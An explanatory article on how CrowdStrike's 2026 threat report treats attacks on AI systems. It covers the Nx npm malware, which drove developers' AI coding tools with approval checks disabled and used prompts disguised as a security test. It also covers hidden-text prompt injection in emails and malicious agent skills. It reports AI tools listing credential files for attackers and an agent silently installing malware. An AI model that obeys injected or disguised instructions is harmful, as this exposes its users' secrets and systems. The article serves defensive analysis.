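# AI systems as attack targets in CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report

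## What the report says about attacks on AI

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose main product, Falcon, is software that tries to detect and stop break-ins on customers' computers. Its annual report describes what attackers did over the previous year. The *2026 Global Threat Report*, published on 24 February 2026, covers 2025. Most of its 58 pages deal with ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), Chinese espionage, break-ins to cloud services and the company's own products. One chapter covers attackers who use AI and attackers who target other people's AI systems.

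CrowdStrike's Counter Adversary Operations team writes the report. In the blog post that launched it, CrowdStrike (2026) described it as the team's most critical observations, so it is a selection. The report draws on telemetry from Falcon, a running record of what happens on customers' machines, which a group called OverWatch searches for malicious activity. It also draws on the work of an incident response team, which helps customers after a break-in, and of intelligence analysts, who track 281 named attackers, 24 of them new in 2025. The last word of each attacker's name gives a country or a motive: PANDA for China, CHOLLIMA for North Korea, SPIDER for criminals. The analysts also read online forums, use other firms' published work, and in one case leaked credentials on purpose to see who would pick them up.

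Evidence of this kind is good for showing that something happened and how. It is much weaker for showing how often it happens, because CrowdStrike's customers are not a random sample of organizations and outsiders cannot inspect the telemetry. CrowdStrike also sells defenses against these attacks, and the report's closing pages advertise a product that monitors AI prompts and agents and a service that probes customers' AI systems for weaknesses. These are reasons to compare the report's headlines with the incidents they are based on, but not to doubt the incidents themselves, some of which other companies have also described.

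### Accelerant and target

A sentence in the press release that CrowdStrike (2026) issued the same day as the report summarizes the AI chapter: "AI is both the accelerant and the target." The sentence is not in the report itself, although Dille (2026) attributed it to the report when covering the launch for the news site MeriTalk.

Calling AI an accelerant means that it speeds up attacks. Attackers use AI to translate the messages that lure victims, to invent job applicants, and to write scripts that they run once inside a network. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024 by "AI-enabled adversaries", its term for attackers that use AI in their operations, whatever they attack. That figure is not a count of attacks on AI, so the claim that AI is also a target needs separate evidence.

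CrowdStrike described AI as both a weapon and a target before and after the 2026 report. Its blog index, *Counter Adversary Operations*, lists a 2025 report under the headline "AI Becomes a Weapon and a Target". In August 2026, announcing its next report on threat hunting, CrowdStrike (2026) called AI a "tool, target, and force multiplier". The February press release says attackers exploited AI development "platforms" and published malicious AI "servers", but the report names only one platform, Langflow, and one server, postmark-mcp.

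### The parts of an AI deployment

These attacks hit the systems an organization runs when it uses AI, such as a program that answers a shop's customer emails.

The program needs a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. Most shops don't run the model themselves. They send requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for what they use. The shop's developers may build the program on an AI development platform such as Langflow, which is software for assembling AI applications from ready-made steps. If the program can act, for example by looking up an order and sending the reply without asking anyone, it is an AI agent. An agent needs connectors to reach the order database and the email service. Many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and are called MCP servers. Every connection needs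 credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens. All of this software relies on packages, which are components that developers download from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript, instead of writing them themselves.

Many of the developers also use command-line AI tools, which run in the terminal on their own machines and can read files and execute commands there.

Together these parts enlarge the shop's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could get in or exert influence. In its August blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) listed secrets, access to models, and computing power as what an attacker would want there. The table lists the attacks that CrowdStrike reported for 2025 and the parts each one involved.

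| Part | What it does | What CrowdStrike reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns input text into answers and decisions | A general description of jailbreaks; no case of tampering with a model or its training data |
| Development platform | Lets developers assemble AI applications | Attackers used a flaw in Langflow to take credentials and install malware, including ransomware |
| Agent or assistant | Reads material and acts on it | Malicious code gave orders to AI tools on developers' machines (the Nx incident); a phishing email carried hidden text meant to confuse an AI email filter |
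| Connector | Links an agent to an outside service | A fake MCP server, postmark-mcp, forwarded users' emails to an attacker |
| Credentials | Open the connections | Someone took the keys that CrowdStrike had leaked on purpose and tried to call a Claude model in seven cloud regions |
| Software packages | Supply the components | Attackers put the malicious Nx code on npm inside packages that developers trusted |

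The Nx incident appears in two rows because the attackers got in through a package and then used an AI tool. Entry through a package makes it a supply chain attack, one that reaches victims through software or services they already trust.

In 2025, attackers targeted the ordinary software around AI models and the text that goes into them. CrowdStrike expects that organizations will also have to defend the models and their training data, but no incident in the report involves an attacker altering either one.

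### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. CrowdStrike distinguishes two techniques that exploit this.

CrowdStrike defines prompt injection as crafting inputs that make an AI-enabled system behave in unintended ways. The company says the danger comes from attackers abusing how these systems process instructions, not from malice in the AI. A jailbreak tries to override a model's safeguards so that it produces content or takes actions it would normally refuse.

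Suppose a customer argues with the shop's email program until it writes something its makers have forbidden. This is a jailbreak, and the person typing is the one who wanted the forbidden text. If a stranger instead sends the shop an email with a line asking the program for a copy of recent orders, that is prompt injection. The request need not be something the model's safeguards forbid, since sending order details is part of the program's job. The harm is that the request came from the wrong person. Because the instruction was inside content the program was reading, this attack is usually called indirect prompt injection. CrowdStrike does not use that term, but its phishing email example fits it exactly.

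CrowdStrike calls the techniques related, and in practice they overlap. An attacker who hides instructions in an email may also have to get past the model's safeguards.

### Where the attacks appear in the report

The AI chapter is about seven pages long, and its title describes adversaries using AI to "enhance and accelerate" their operations. Most of the chapter covers attackers' own use of AI, including a chart that compares the number of AI-related incidents in 2024 and 2025 at successive stages of an attack. The section "Threats to AI systems" follows and takes up about two pages, including the chapter's outlook.

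A diagram on those pages has two categories, each with one example. The first is the direct exploitation of vulnerabilities in AI platforms and tools, such as a group's use of the Langflow flaw to spread the Cerber ransomware. The second is getting past security controls by imitating trusted AI infrastructure and tools, as with the fake MCP server. Unlike the chart of attackers' AI use, the diagram includes no numbers. It also omits prompt injection, which CrowdStrike covers separately on the next page.

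CrowdStrike's headline evidence that AI has become a target is the Nx incident, in which attackers sent malicious prompts to AI tools at more than 90 organizations. The full report describes the incident under "Technical Operations", among the ways attackers use AI, next to malware that an AI helped to write. The shorter version for executives, CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026), puts it under the heading "AI has become a target". The summary reprints the two-category diagram but omits the passage on prompt injection.

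The Nx case could reasonably be classed as either a use of AI or an attack on it. The attackers wanted credentials and cryptocurrency and used the victims' AI tools to find them, which makes it a case of using AI. But the victims had installed and trusted those tools, and the attackers used them against their owners. The choice mostly affects the size of the "target" category. Nx involved more than 90 organizations, and without it the category contains only one fake connector, one email, and Langflow, for which the report gives no number of victims.

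CrowdStrike attributes none of these incidents to any of its 281 named adversaries. It describes the attacker in the Nx incident as unidentified and refers to "numerous threat actors" in the Langflow case. The only groups named in "Threats to AI systems" are two criminal groups, COOKIE SPIDER and BRASH SPIDER, and what they made does not attack AI.

### Malware that only pretends to be AI

COOKIE SPIDER developed SHAMOS, and BRASH SPIDER developed Doshell Stealer. Both are information stealers for Macs, which collect passwords and other valuable data and send them to a criminal. The report mentions them because criminals disguised them as language models such as DeepSeek or as promotional material for nonexistent AI projects. CrowdStrike states that this activity does not directly target generative AI.

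CrowdStrike's earlier account of the malware, *Falcon Platform Prevents COOKIE SPIDER’s SHAMOS Delivery on macOS*, shows that its link to AI is loose. COOKIE SPIDER rents SHAMOS out to other criminals, who in June 2025 were buying search advertisements aimed at people with everyday Mac problems. The advertisements led to a fake help page with instructions to paste one line into the Terminal, the Mac's command window. That line fetched a script that captured the user's password and installed SHAMOS, which then searched for browser data, notes, stored passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Later versions of the lure offered free video editors, design programs, dictation tools and AI software.

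The SHAMOS campaign tried to compromise more than 300 customer environments between June and August 2025, over three times the number in the Nx headline. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Falcon blocked the SHAMOS attempts, whereas the Nx customers were already running the malicious code. Even so, counting AI-themed malware as attacks on AI would give a very different total.

Doshell Stealer is an odder inclusion because its makers stopped renting it out before the year the report covers. According to CrowdStrike's profile of the group, *Brash Spider*, they rented it out from September 2023 to July 2024 and have since moved on to a successor called Odyssey.

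CrowdStrike also mentions a variant that involves a real AI system, in which criminals spread SHAMOS through shared ChatGPT links. These links lead to public copies of a conversation, which any user can create. In December 2025, two other security companies described the same method being used to spread Atomic macOS Stealer, the family to which SHAMOS belongs. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reconstructs a case in which a Mac user searched for ways to clear disk space, found a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results, and ran the command it recommended. Investigators then found the same instructions in a conversation on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Kaspersky (2025) found paid advertisements leading to a shared conversation that posed as an installation guide for ChatGPT Atlas. The attackers had used prompts to get ChatGPT to write the guide, then trimmed the conversation until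 only the instructions were left.

People believed the pages because they really were on the chatbots' own websites. The attackers had used ChatGPT to help write the pages and to publish them, without breaking into it or turning it against its own users. Such cases differ from attacks on AI, which work only if the victim is running an AI system. The Langflow flaw, for example, is useless against an organization without Langflow. SHAMOS works on any Mac whose owner will paste a line into the Terminal. So does MacSync Stealer, which criminals advertised to people searching for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team warned in *Warning for Mac users*.

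Under the same test, a slightly later campaign with the same malware family does count as an attack on an AI system, because it had to deceive an AI agent before it could deceive the user. In 2026 Trend Micro found Atomic macOS Stealer spreading through "skills" for the agent OpenClaw. A skill is a file of instructions that teaches an agent a new task. Trend Micro identified 39 skills with instructions to first install a fake piece of required software. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it either installed the software silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. When it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it recognized the trick and stopped.

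### How new the threats are

CrowdStrike's analysts describe the threats to AI in calmer terms than its press office does. In the outlook at the end of the AI chapter, they write that the threats arising from AI in core business processes are "not fundamentally novel". They see the difficulty as having more to protect, since organizations must now secure models, training data and agents on top of everything they had before, often with little view of what their AI systems are doing.

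Earlier in the chapter, the analysts make a similar remark about attackers' use of AI. They write that AI has so far mainly strengthened techniques attackers already had, and has not created new ways in. This is the remark that reached the trade press. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, repeated it but did not mention attacks on AI systems.

"Not fundamentally novel" fairly describes most of the incidents. The Langflow flaw allowed code injection, which means an outsider could run code of their choice on the server, and such flaws have been found in web software for decades. The makers of postmark-mcp impersonated a trusted component, which is an old trick on package registries. The Nx attackers also began with a poisoned package, but using plain-language instructions to get the victim's own AI assistant to carry out part of the theft was newer.

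Prompt injection fits the description least well. It resembles older attacks that smuggle commands into a database through a web form, but programmers can prevent those by keeping commands and data separate, whereas a language model takes in both as one text. CrowdStrike's evidence is also weakest for prompt injection. The only example in the report is the phishing email, introduced as a "reported case", and the analysts add that such techniques have not yet proved consistently effective at scale.

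## Malicious prompts sent to AI tools on developers' machines

Most of CrowdStrike's evidence that attackers target AI comes from the Nx incident. This is also the easiest part of its report to check, because the attacker put the stolen data on public web pages, where several security companies could download and count it. Nx is a build system that compiles and tests large JavaScript projects. In August 2025, an unidentified attacker published malicious versions of it on npm. The malware stole developers' credentials, and one of its steps was to prompt AI tools on the victim's machine to identify files worth taking.

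### How the attacker got a publishing token

The Nx team keeps its code on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a "pull request". Projects there often have workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically in response to certain events. On 21 August the team added a workflow to check that pull request titles were in the right format.

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, reproduces the team's later advisory, which describes two mistakes in the workflow. It pasted each pull request's title into a command without cleaning it, so a title written as a command would run as one. The workflow also ran with the project's own permissions, even when a stranger had opened the pull request.

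A little over six hours later, someone pointed out the flaw on X. The team saw the post the next day and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. But older branches still contained it, and GitHub runs the version in the branch that a pull request targets. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request with a malicious title, apparently against one of those older branches.

The title-checking workflow had no secrets to steal, so the team had thought it fairly harmless, but it had permission to start the workflow that publishes Nx to npm. The attacker used it to run a maliciously altered version of that publishing workflow, which sent out Nx's npm token, the credential that lets a program publish packages.

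*S1ngularity*, Nx's own postmortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), explains that two older settings helped the attackers. Nx's repository still gave workflows write access by default, because GitHub had switched new repositories to read-only in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged. The publishing workflow also had a manual start button, which let programs as well as people start it.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates the break-in to mid-September and attributes it to phishing of npm maintainers, but both claims conflict with Nx's logs. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package Security* (2025) includes an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the flawed workflow. Nx has not confirmed this in either of its accounts.

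### Nineteen poisoned packages

The attacker started publishing at 22:31 on 26 August (all times here are UTC). In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, a study for the security company Safety, McCarty (2025) counted 19 malicious versions of eight packages, all published within about two hours.

Nx normally publishes its releases with provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious versions had none, which later helped the team work out what had happened. The missing provenance didn't stop anyone from installing them, because npm doesn't require it. The attacker also didn't need a second login factor, because Nx required one to log in to npm but not to publish with a token.

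Many victims were infected without choosing to install anything. Nx Console, an add-on for the code editor VS Code, fetched the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so people could get the malicious version just by opening the editor while that version was the latest. Some of them had no projects that used Nx.

A user reported the problem at 00:30. The Nx team did not notice for almost an hour and a half, and the attacker published two more versions in the meantime.

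Sources disagree about how long the packages stayed up. Strumpflohner gives four hours, which matches the advisory's time of 02:44 for npm's removal of most of them. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, a report from the security company StepSecurity, gives five hours and 20 minutes, as does Snyk. That longer window ends at 03:52, when Nx's owner revoked the compromised access, over an hour after npm had removed most of the packages. Two lesser-known packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed up for almost twelve hours, until npm removed them at 10:20, according to the advisory on OSV.

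### What the install script did

npm allows a package to run a script as soon as it has been installed, and that is where the attacker put the malware. On Windows the script quit immediately. On Macs and Linux machines it copied the user's GitHub token, npm login details and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys. Ordinary code did all of this, without any AI.

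The script also checked for three command-line AI tools: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It prompted any it found to search the machine for interesting files and save a list of their locations in a text file. The code Snyk published shows that the script itself then opened the listed files and copied their contents.

The malware uploaded the stolen data to a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account. The repository's name began with "s1ngularity-repository", which gave the incident its nickname. The data was encoded, but anyone could decode it. Finally, the malware sabotaged the machine by adding a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a terminal opens.

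The upload worked only if GitHub's command-line tool was installed and logged in. On other machines the malware could collect data but not send it, so counts based on the public repositories miss those victims.

### Three waves of leaks

GitHub hid the repositories at about 09:00 on 27 August. *s1ngularity* (2025), the first account by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that they were exposed for around eight hours, long enough for the attacker and anyone else to download them.

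Hiding the repositories did not cancel the tokens inside them. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later analysis by Wiz, reported that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, a day after GitHub hid the repositories. That afternoon someone began using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Nearly 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

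GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for leaked credentials, made its own counts of the first two waves.

| Wave | What happened | Wiz's count | GitGuardian's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 August | The malware uploaded stolen credentials | Over 1,700 users; over 2,000 verified secrets | 1,079 repositories containing secrets; 2,349 distinct secrets |
| 28–29 August | An attacker used stolen tokens to make private repositories public | At least 480 accounts; over 6,700 repositories | 10,767 repositories; 82,901 secrets |
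| From 31 August | An attacker published one organization's repositories through two accounts | Over 500 repositories | None given |

The first-wave figures are reasonably consistent. GitGuardian counted repositories within about a day, whereas Wiz counted users and had longer to find them. Their totals for secrets are close.

The gap between the two companies' counts for the second wave is harder to explain. Wiz first reported at least 3,000 repositories, then at least 5,500, then at least 6,700. GitGuardian used the events GitHub logs whenever a private repository becomes public, which should be fairly complete. Neither company has explained the difference of about 4,000, so "at least 6,700" is the safe figure, though the true number may be much higher.

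Press reports often combined the waves into one total. SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined* gives more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories, citing the news site BleepingComputer. The repository figure is the sum of Wiz's figures for the second and third waves. The account figure appears to add the 1,700 users affected in the first wave to the 480 accounts in the second. If so, it probably counts some people twice, because the second wave used tokens stolen in the first. The overlap would be limited, since roughly 300 of the 480 accounts belonged to organizations, according to SecurityWeek.

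Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a case in which a company employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console add-on, and the malware uploaded the employee's GitHub token. Within three days, intruders had used the token to get into the company's Amazon cloud account and make themselves administrators. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

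Google Cloud's investigators say the malware used the AI tool on that machine to "attempt" a search, although a diagram in the same report shows AI helping to find the stolen keys. The script did not need AI to get a GitHub token, which it requested from GitHub's own command-line tool.

### Why borrow the victim's AI tool

An attacker who can already run code on a machine can search it without AI, as malware has done for decades. AI tools are attractive partly because they are already installed and people trust them. In an interview with Okta, McCarty compared the technique to "living off the land", the security industry's term for attacking a computer with legitimate programs already installed on it. Security software that looks for suspicious programs may not react when a developer's usual assistant searches some folders, because the assistant routinely does this.

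An AI tool can also adapt. In one of McCarty's tests, Gemini wrote a search command that failed because the Mac did not support some of its options, then corrected the command and ran it again. The author of a fixed script would have had to foresee the problem. With an AI tool, the attacker can describe what kind of file is valuable and leave the tool to find such files on a particular machine. Wiz sees the same advantages, flexibility and a chance of escaping detection, but notes that an AI step is less reliable because it has more preconditions and more ways to fail.

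The Nx attacker made little use of the flexibility. The first prompt listed folders to search and filename patterns to match in so much detail that a few lines of ordinary code could have done the same job more reliably.

Command-line AI tools normally ask the user before running a command or changing a file, which would have exposed the attack. But all three tools have a setting that turns these requests off, intended for developers who want the tool to work unattended. The malware started each tool with that setting on, so the victim didn't need to have chosen it. Approval requests protect users from the AI's mistakes, but they offer little protection from a program that is already running as the user and can start the AI with any settings.

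Some restrictions still worked. Wiz found cases in which Claude Code did not enter its unattended mode because the user had never approved that mode. Gemini kept its default limit to the current working folder even with its confirmation questions turned off, and Wiz estimated that this limit blocked almost a quarter of the attempts to use Gemini.

### How often it worked

GitGuardian found that a third of the compromised systems had at least one AI tool. The malware targeted these tools on 366 systems, and the tool wrote the requested file on 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian's analysts think that many of the others refused, and some tools explicitly refused to run commands that looked like credential theft.

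A third of the 1,079 systems in GitGuardian's sample is roughly 366, so the two numbers probably describe the same group. In that case, an AI tool produced the file on about 9% of all the compromised systems. Even that figure overstates the attacker's success, because a tool could write the file without putting anything useful in it.

Wiz examined data from more than a thousand victims and found AI tools on about half of the machines. Claude was the most common, with Gemini on about 15% and Amazon Q on 5%. Many of the tools did not work, for example because the user had run out of credit or had not set up a login. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests it received. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.

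In many of the cases where a tool did run the search, it looked only in Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless Nx files. Wiz concluded that the AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. This figure may not be comparable to GitGuardian's 26%, which is a share of systems with an AI tool. Wiz did not say what its figure was a share of, but it may well have meant all victims, since it saw files leak from 225 users in a sample of just over a thousand.

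The same 225 users help explain Wiz's claim, made within days of the attack, that the AI activity had succeeded in "hundreds of cases". This is true if success means that the malware uploaded files from the list, but Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms, in the roughly 20,000 files leaked this way. It saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data. The malware's ordinary code supplied nearly all of the more than 2,000 secrets leaked in the first wave, including the GitHub tokens that made the second wave possible.

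### Four prompts in two hours

The attacker kept changing the prompts, apparently after noticing that they were not working well. Wiz identified at least three versions and McCarty identified four. McCarty's count is probably right, because Nx's own advisory includes the prompt missing from Wiz's list.

McCarty ran all four through Claude and Gemini on an isolated Mac, with the approval questions turned off as in the attack.

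| First published | What the prompt asked for | Success with Gemini | Success with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:31 | Cryptocurrency wallets, keys and password files | 100% | 0% |
| 23:54 | Text files of many kinds, supposedly for an authorized security test | 50% | 100% |
| 00:17 | Configuration and other text files, with no mention of a security test | 0% | 20% |
| 00:37 | Configuration files, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

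Claude refused the openly criminal request every time but complied with the disguised one. Gemini complied with the first prompt, and its later failures were due more to the limit on folders than to any objection to the task. On the third prompt, Gemini couldn't write its list where the malware would look for it, so it saved an empty one elsewhere.

These percentages are rough. McCarty tested one computer, did not test Amazon Q, and had 11 of the 19 malicious packages. The 20% is two successes in ten runs. One of the 50% figures comes from five runs. Two of them produced the file, and even then Gemini reported that it could not write it. McCarty also started the tools in an empty folder, so any search confined to that folder looked like a complete failure.

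A long list was not necessarily useful, either. Claude's answer to the second prompt had 181,071 entries, which McCarty describes as files with potential credentials. Most were presumably worthless, because the prompt had asked for almost any plain text, including readme files and licenses.

McCarty's results also conflict with Wiz's on whether it helped to disguise the prompt as a security test. Wiz found that the words "penetration testing", the industry's name for an authorized break-in, led to more refusals on real victims' machines. On McCarty's machine, Claude accepted the same prompt every time. The difference might be due to model versions, settings, or chance in a small number of runs. Wiz's data is the better guide to what happened in August 2025 because it comes from the victims' machines. McCarty's tests are more useful for showing how much the outcome depended on the prompt's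 wording and on which tool the victim had.

McCarty concluded that the attacker had done little testing in advance and was in effect experimenting on the victims. The last prompt supports this, because it told the AI tool that it was running on Linux, when 85% of the infected systems in GitGuardian's data were Macs.

Later malware addressed one of these weaknesses. In April 2026, GitGuardian (2026) analyzed a program that looks for six AI coding assistants, sends all of them a short greeting, and uses whichever answers first. This avoids sending the real request to a tool that has no credit or isn't logged in.

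### From 90 customers to 90 manipulated AI tools

The full report states that CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers "whose systems were running this malicious adversary-originated code". The code was the Nx malware, which the report correctly describes as designed to use victims' AI tools.

In its press release, CrowdStrike turned this into a statement about the AI tools themselves, saying that adversaries were "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations", under a heading that called prompts "the new malware". CrowdStrike used nearly the same wording in its executive summary. MeriTalk (2026) went further and reported that adversaries had exploited more than 90 organizations by manipulating AI tools, which suggests that the attackers got in through the AI tools.

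The Nx malware could run on a machine without any AI tool receiving a prompt. If the machine had no AI tool, the script still stole the GitHub and npm credentials. On Windows, it stopped before doing anything. If a tool was installed, its login might not work or the model might refuse, and a tool that complied might list only Nx's own files. CrowdStrike has not said how many of the 90 customers had an AI tool on the affected machines, or how many of those tools responded.

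The other companies' data can be used to illustrate the difference, but not to estimate it. If each customer had one affected machine, and those machines resembled the ones in GitGuardian's sample, about 30 of the 90 customers would have had an AI tool, and at about eight the tool would have written the file. With Wiz's estimate that half of victims had a tool, the 30 becomes 45. The real numbers could be higher, because a large company might have had dozens of affected developers, and only one of them needed an assistant that complied. They could also be lower if CrowdStrike's software stopped the script partway. "More than 90" is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of these customers at which an AI tool took part.

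The figure of 90 also doesn't measure how large the incident was. It counts only the affected organizations that were CrowdStrike customers and that its staff dealt with, while over 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The press release therefore overstates what happened to AI tools but covers only a small part of the attack's total damage.

The press release's mention of cryptocurrency accurately describes the attacker's aim, at least at first. Only the earliest prompt included a request for wallets by name.

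### Prompt injection or ordinary malware

The press release's phrase "injecting malicious prompts" suggests prompt injection. CrowdStrike's definition of that term is broad enough to include the Nx prompts, because the people who had installed Claude Code or Gemini didn't intend the tools to make lists for an attacker.

The Nx malware, by contrast, started the AI tool itself and gave it instructions through the same channel the user would have used, so they appeared to come from the user. It did not have to hide instructions in an email or a web page and rely on the model mistaking them for the user's.

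The second prompt did include a jailbreak attempt, claiming an authorized security test to get past the model's safeguards. But the attacker was already running code on the machine before any model received a prompt. The incident is therefore more accurately described as malware that used an AI tool, which is consistent with how CrowdStrike's analysts classed it in the full report. Google Cloud treats it the same way and recommends monitoring AI tools as closely as the command-line programs that administrators use.

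The label matters because these prompts arrived inside a software package, so a filter that checks incoming emails or web pages for hidden instructions would have missed them. The most direct way to stop them was to block the package's install script from running.

Part of the incident is still arguably an attack on AI. Unlike the SHAMOS malware, the Nx file search needed the victim to have an AI tool, and it turned off that tool's requests for approval so that it could run. The rest of the Nx attack, which did nearly all the damage, would have gone ahead on a machine with no AI.

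## Hidden instructions and hijacked AI agents

The Nx attacker had to get malware onto a machine before prompting any AI tool there. With indirect prompt injection, an attacker only has to put text where someone else's AI system will read it, for example by sending an email.

### Why a model can mistake text for instructions

A language model works on a single sequence of text. When an AI assistant handles an email, the program around the model combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. The model then writes its answer a small piece at a time, and anything in the sequence can influence each piece.

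Developers train models to put the operator's instructions ahead of the material they are reading. This helps, but models only tend to follow that training, and no known method guarantees that a model will never treat text in an email as a command. The process that lets the model understand the email also lets the email affect what it does next.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email would make it useless for much office work, such as handling a customer's request to send an invoice to a new address or a colleague's request for a file by Friday. Such a request is an attack if the sender has no right to make it, and often nothing in the text reveals that. Human staff have the same difficulty, which is why fraudsters send fake invoices to accounts departments.

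Attackers can also keep trying. If an injection works one time in a hundred and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails against a model will probably fail again, so an attacker would need to vary the wording, as the Nx attacker did.

### An agent that reads and sends email

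Imagine the office manager of a building firm has an AI agent that can read the firm's mailbox and send replies. Every morning she asks it to deal with the routine messages. One day a message arrives that looks like a supplier's question about a delivery. It also contains a paragraph of white text on a white background, with an instruction to send last month's invoices to an outside address for an audit.

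The manager can't see the white paragraph, but the agent can because it receives the email as text, not as an image. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it looks for the invoices and writes a request to send them. The model can't send email itself, so the program around it carries out the request after confirming that the agent has permission to send email. The firm's mail server accepts the message because it comes from the firm's own account. The agent then answers the question about the delivery, and the manager sees an ordinary reply.

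The agent used the manager's authority for an attacker who had not stolen a password or installed any malware. Programmers have long called this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it into using it for them.

The harm the hidden paragraph can do depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent could only read email, the worst result would be a misleading summary. Because it can also send email, it can send documents outside the firm. If it could also create forwarding rules, or save notes that it consults in later sessions, one email could affect the firm's correspondence long after the manager had deleted it.

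In July 2025 the technology news site TechSpot reported that researchers had demonstrated the read-only version of the attack on the email summaries that Google's Gemini produces. The researchers hid instructions in an email by making the text white and setting its size to zero. Gemini followed them, and its summary could then include a convincing warning that the user's Gmail account was compromised, with a phone number to call and a reference code to give. 0din, a Mozilla program that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, provided the analysis and rated the risk as moderate because the user still had to act on the warning.

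That was a test by researchers, with no victims. It is good evidence that hidden text could steer a widely used assistant in 2025, but it does not show how often criminals were trying it.

### The phishing email with a hidden prompt

CrowdStrike gives one case of prompt injection. Criminals hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorts incoming mail, hoping the email would escape detection. CrowdStrike does not name its source, but the description closely matches an email from August 2025 that a researcher called Anurag analyzed.

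Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* gives the email's subject line as "Login Expiry Notice", followed by a time on 20 August 2025. The email warned recipients that their password was about to expire and urged them to confirm their login details. A week before, Anurag had described an earlier version of the campaign, which relied on urgency and on redirecting people from page to page but had no hidden prompt.

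The prompt was in the email's plain-text part, according to promptbait (2025), a personal blog. Many emails contain the same message twice, once with formatting and once as plain text for programs that cannot display the formatting. Most people see only the formatted version, so they would miss anything added to the plain text, but an automated filter may well read both.

According to promptbait, the hidden text was meant to send an AI system into long chains of reasoning so that it would not label the email as phishing. This is a modest aim compared with stealing invoices, but an attacker can gain little else from a filter that only sorts mail.

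Even if the trick worked on the model, the attack might still have failed. A filter that runs out of time could deliver the email, but it could also hold it for a person to check. Email services also check the sender's address and the links in a message, often without using a language model, and the hidden text would not affect those checks. An email that reached the inbox would still have to persuade someone to type in a password.

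Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing Campaign*, called the email's hidden text "possible" prompt injection. CrowdStrike says the text made evasion more likely, but it does not identify a filter that failed or a person whose password was stolen. The email is therefore evidence that criminals were trying prompt injection in 2025, but only weak evidence that it worked.

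CrowdStrike's analysts largely agree, writing that attackers "have begun experimenting" with prompt injection against AI security tools, but that the techniques have not worked consistently at scale. In the report's foreword, the chief executive goes further, stating that adversaries exploited legitimate AI tools with malicious prompts that "generated unauthorized commands". That description seems to fit the Nx incident better than the phishing email.

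"Consistent effectiveness at scale" is also a demanding standard, and it applies to some attackers more than others. Someone sending millions of phishing emails needs a trick that works against many different filters, while an attacker who wants one company's secrets may need it to work only once.

### Coding agents that read public issues

Software projects are an obvious target for prompt injection because they accept text from strangers. On GitHub, anyone with an account can normally open an "issue" on a public project to report a bug or ask for a feature. Large projects get more issues than their maintainers can comfortably read. An AI agent can sort them, look for duplicates or attempt a fix, but it has to read whatever the stranger wrote, and it may also need to run commands, change code and post replies.

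The Nx break-in began with a workflow that ran a stranger's pull request title as a command. If an agent did that workflow's job, the attacker wouldn't need to write valid code. A plain English request in a long bug report might be enough. The flaw would also be harder to fix, because a programmer can rewrite a workflow to treat a title purely as data but can't be certain that a model will treat a bug report the same way.

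What the attacker could gain depends on what else the agent can access. Anyone can already read a public project's code, but if the agent can also open the owner's private projects, it could copy private code into a public reply, where the attacker could read it. If the agent can change code or start a release, a successful injection could become a supply chain attack on everyone who installs the software.

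Developers can face this risk without setting up any automatic workflow. When a developer asks a coding assistant to look through a project's open issues, the assistant reads text written by strangers in a session that may have access to everything on the developer's machine.

Approval requests should be more useful here than against the Nx malware, which could turn them off. An attacker who has only written an issue does not control how the developer starts the tool. If the requests are on, the developer could notice that an assistant working on a bug report is trying to open an unrelated private project. But the developer would have to read each request before agreeing to it, which is a lot to expect of someone who approves dozens a day.

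### Agents as malicious insiders

In its outlook, CrowdStrike forecasts that adversaries may try to compromise trusted AI agents, "effectively creating malicious insiders". A malicious insider is someone who misuses access their organization gave them, such as an employee who copies the customer list before leaving. Malicious insiders are hard to catch because they don't need to break in, and most of what they do looks like normal work.

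A hijacked agent would have the same advantages. At the building firm, the email with the invoices came from the right account, and sending email was part of the agent's job. A security team looking for malware or a stolen password would have found neither.

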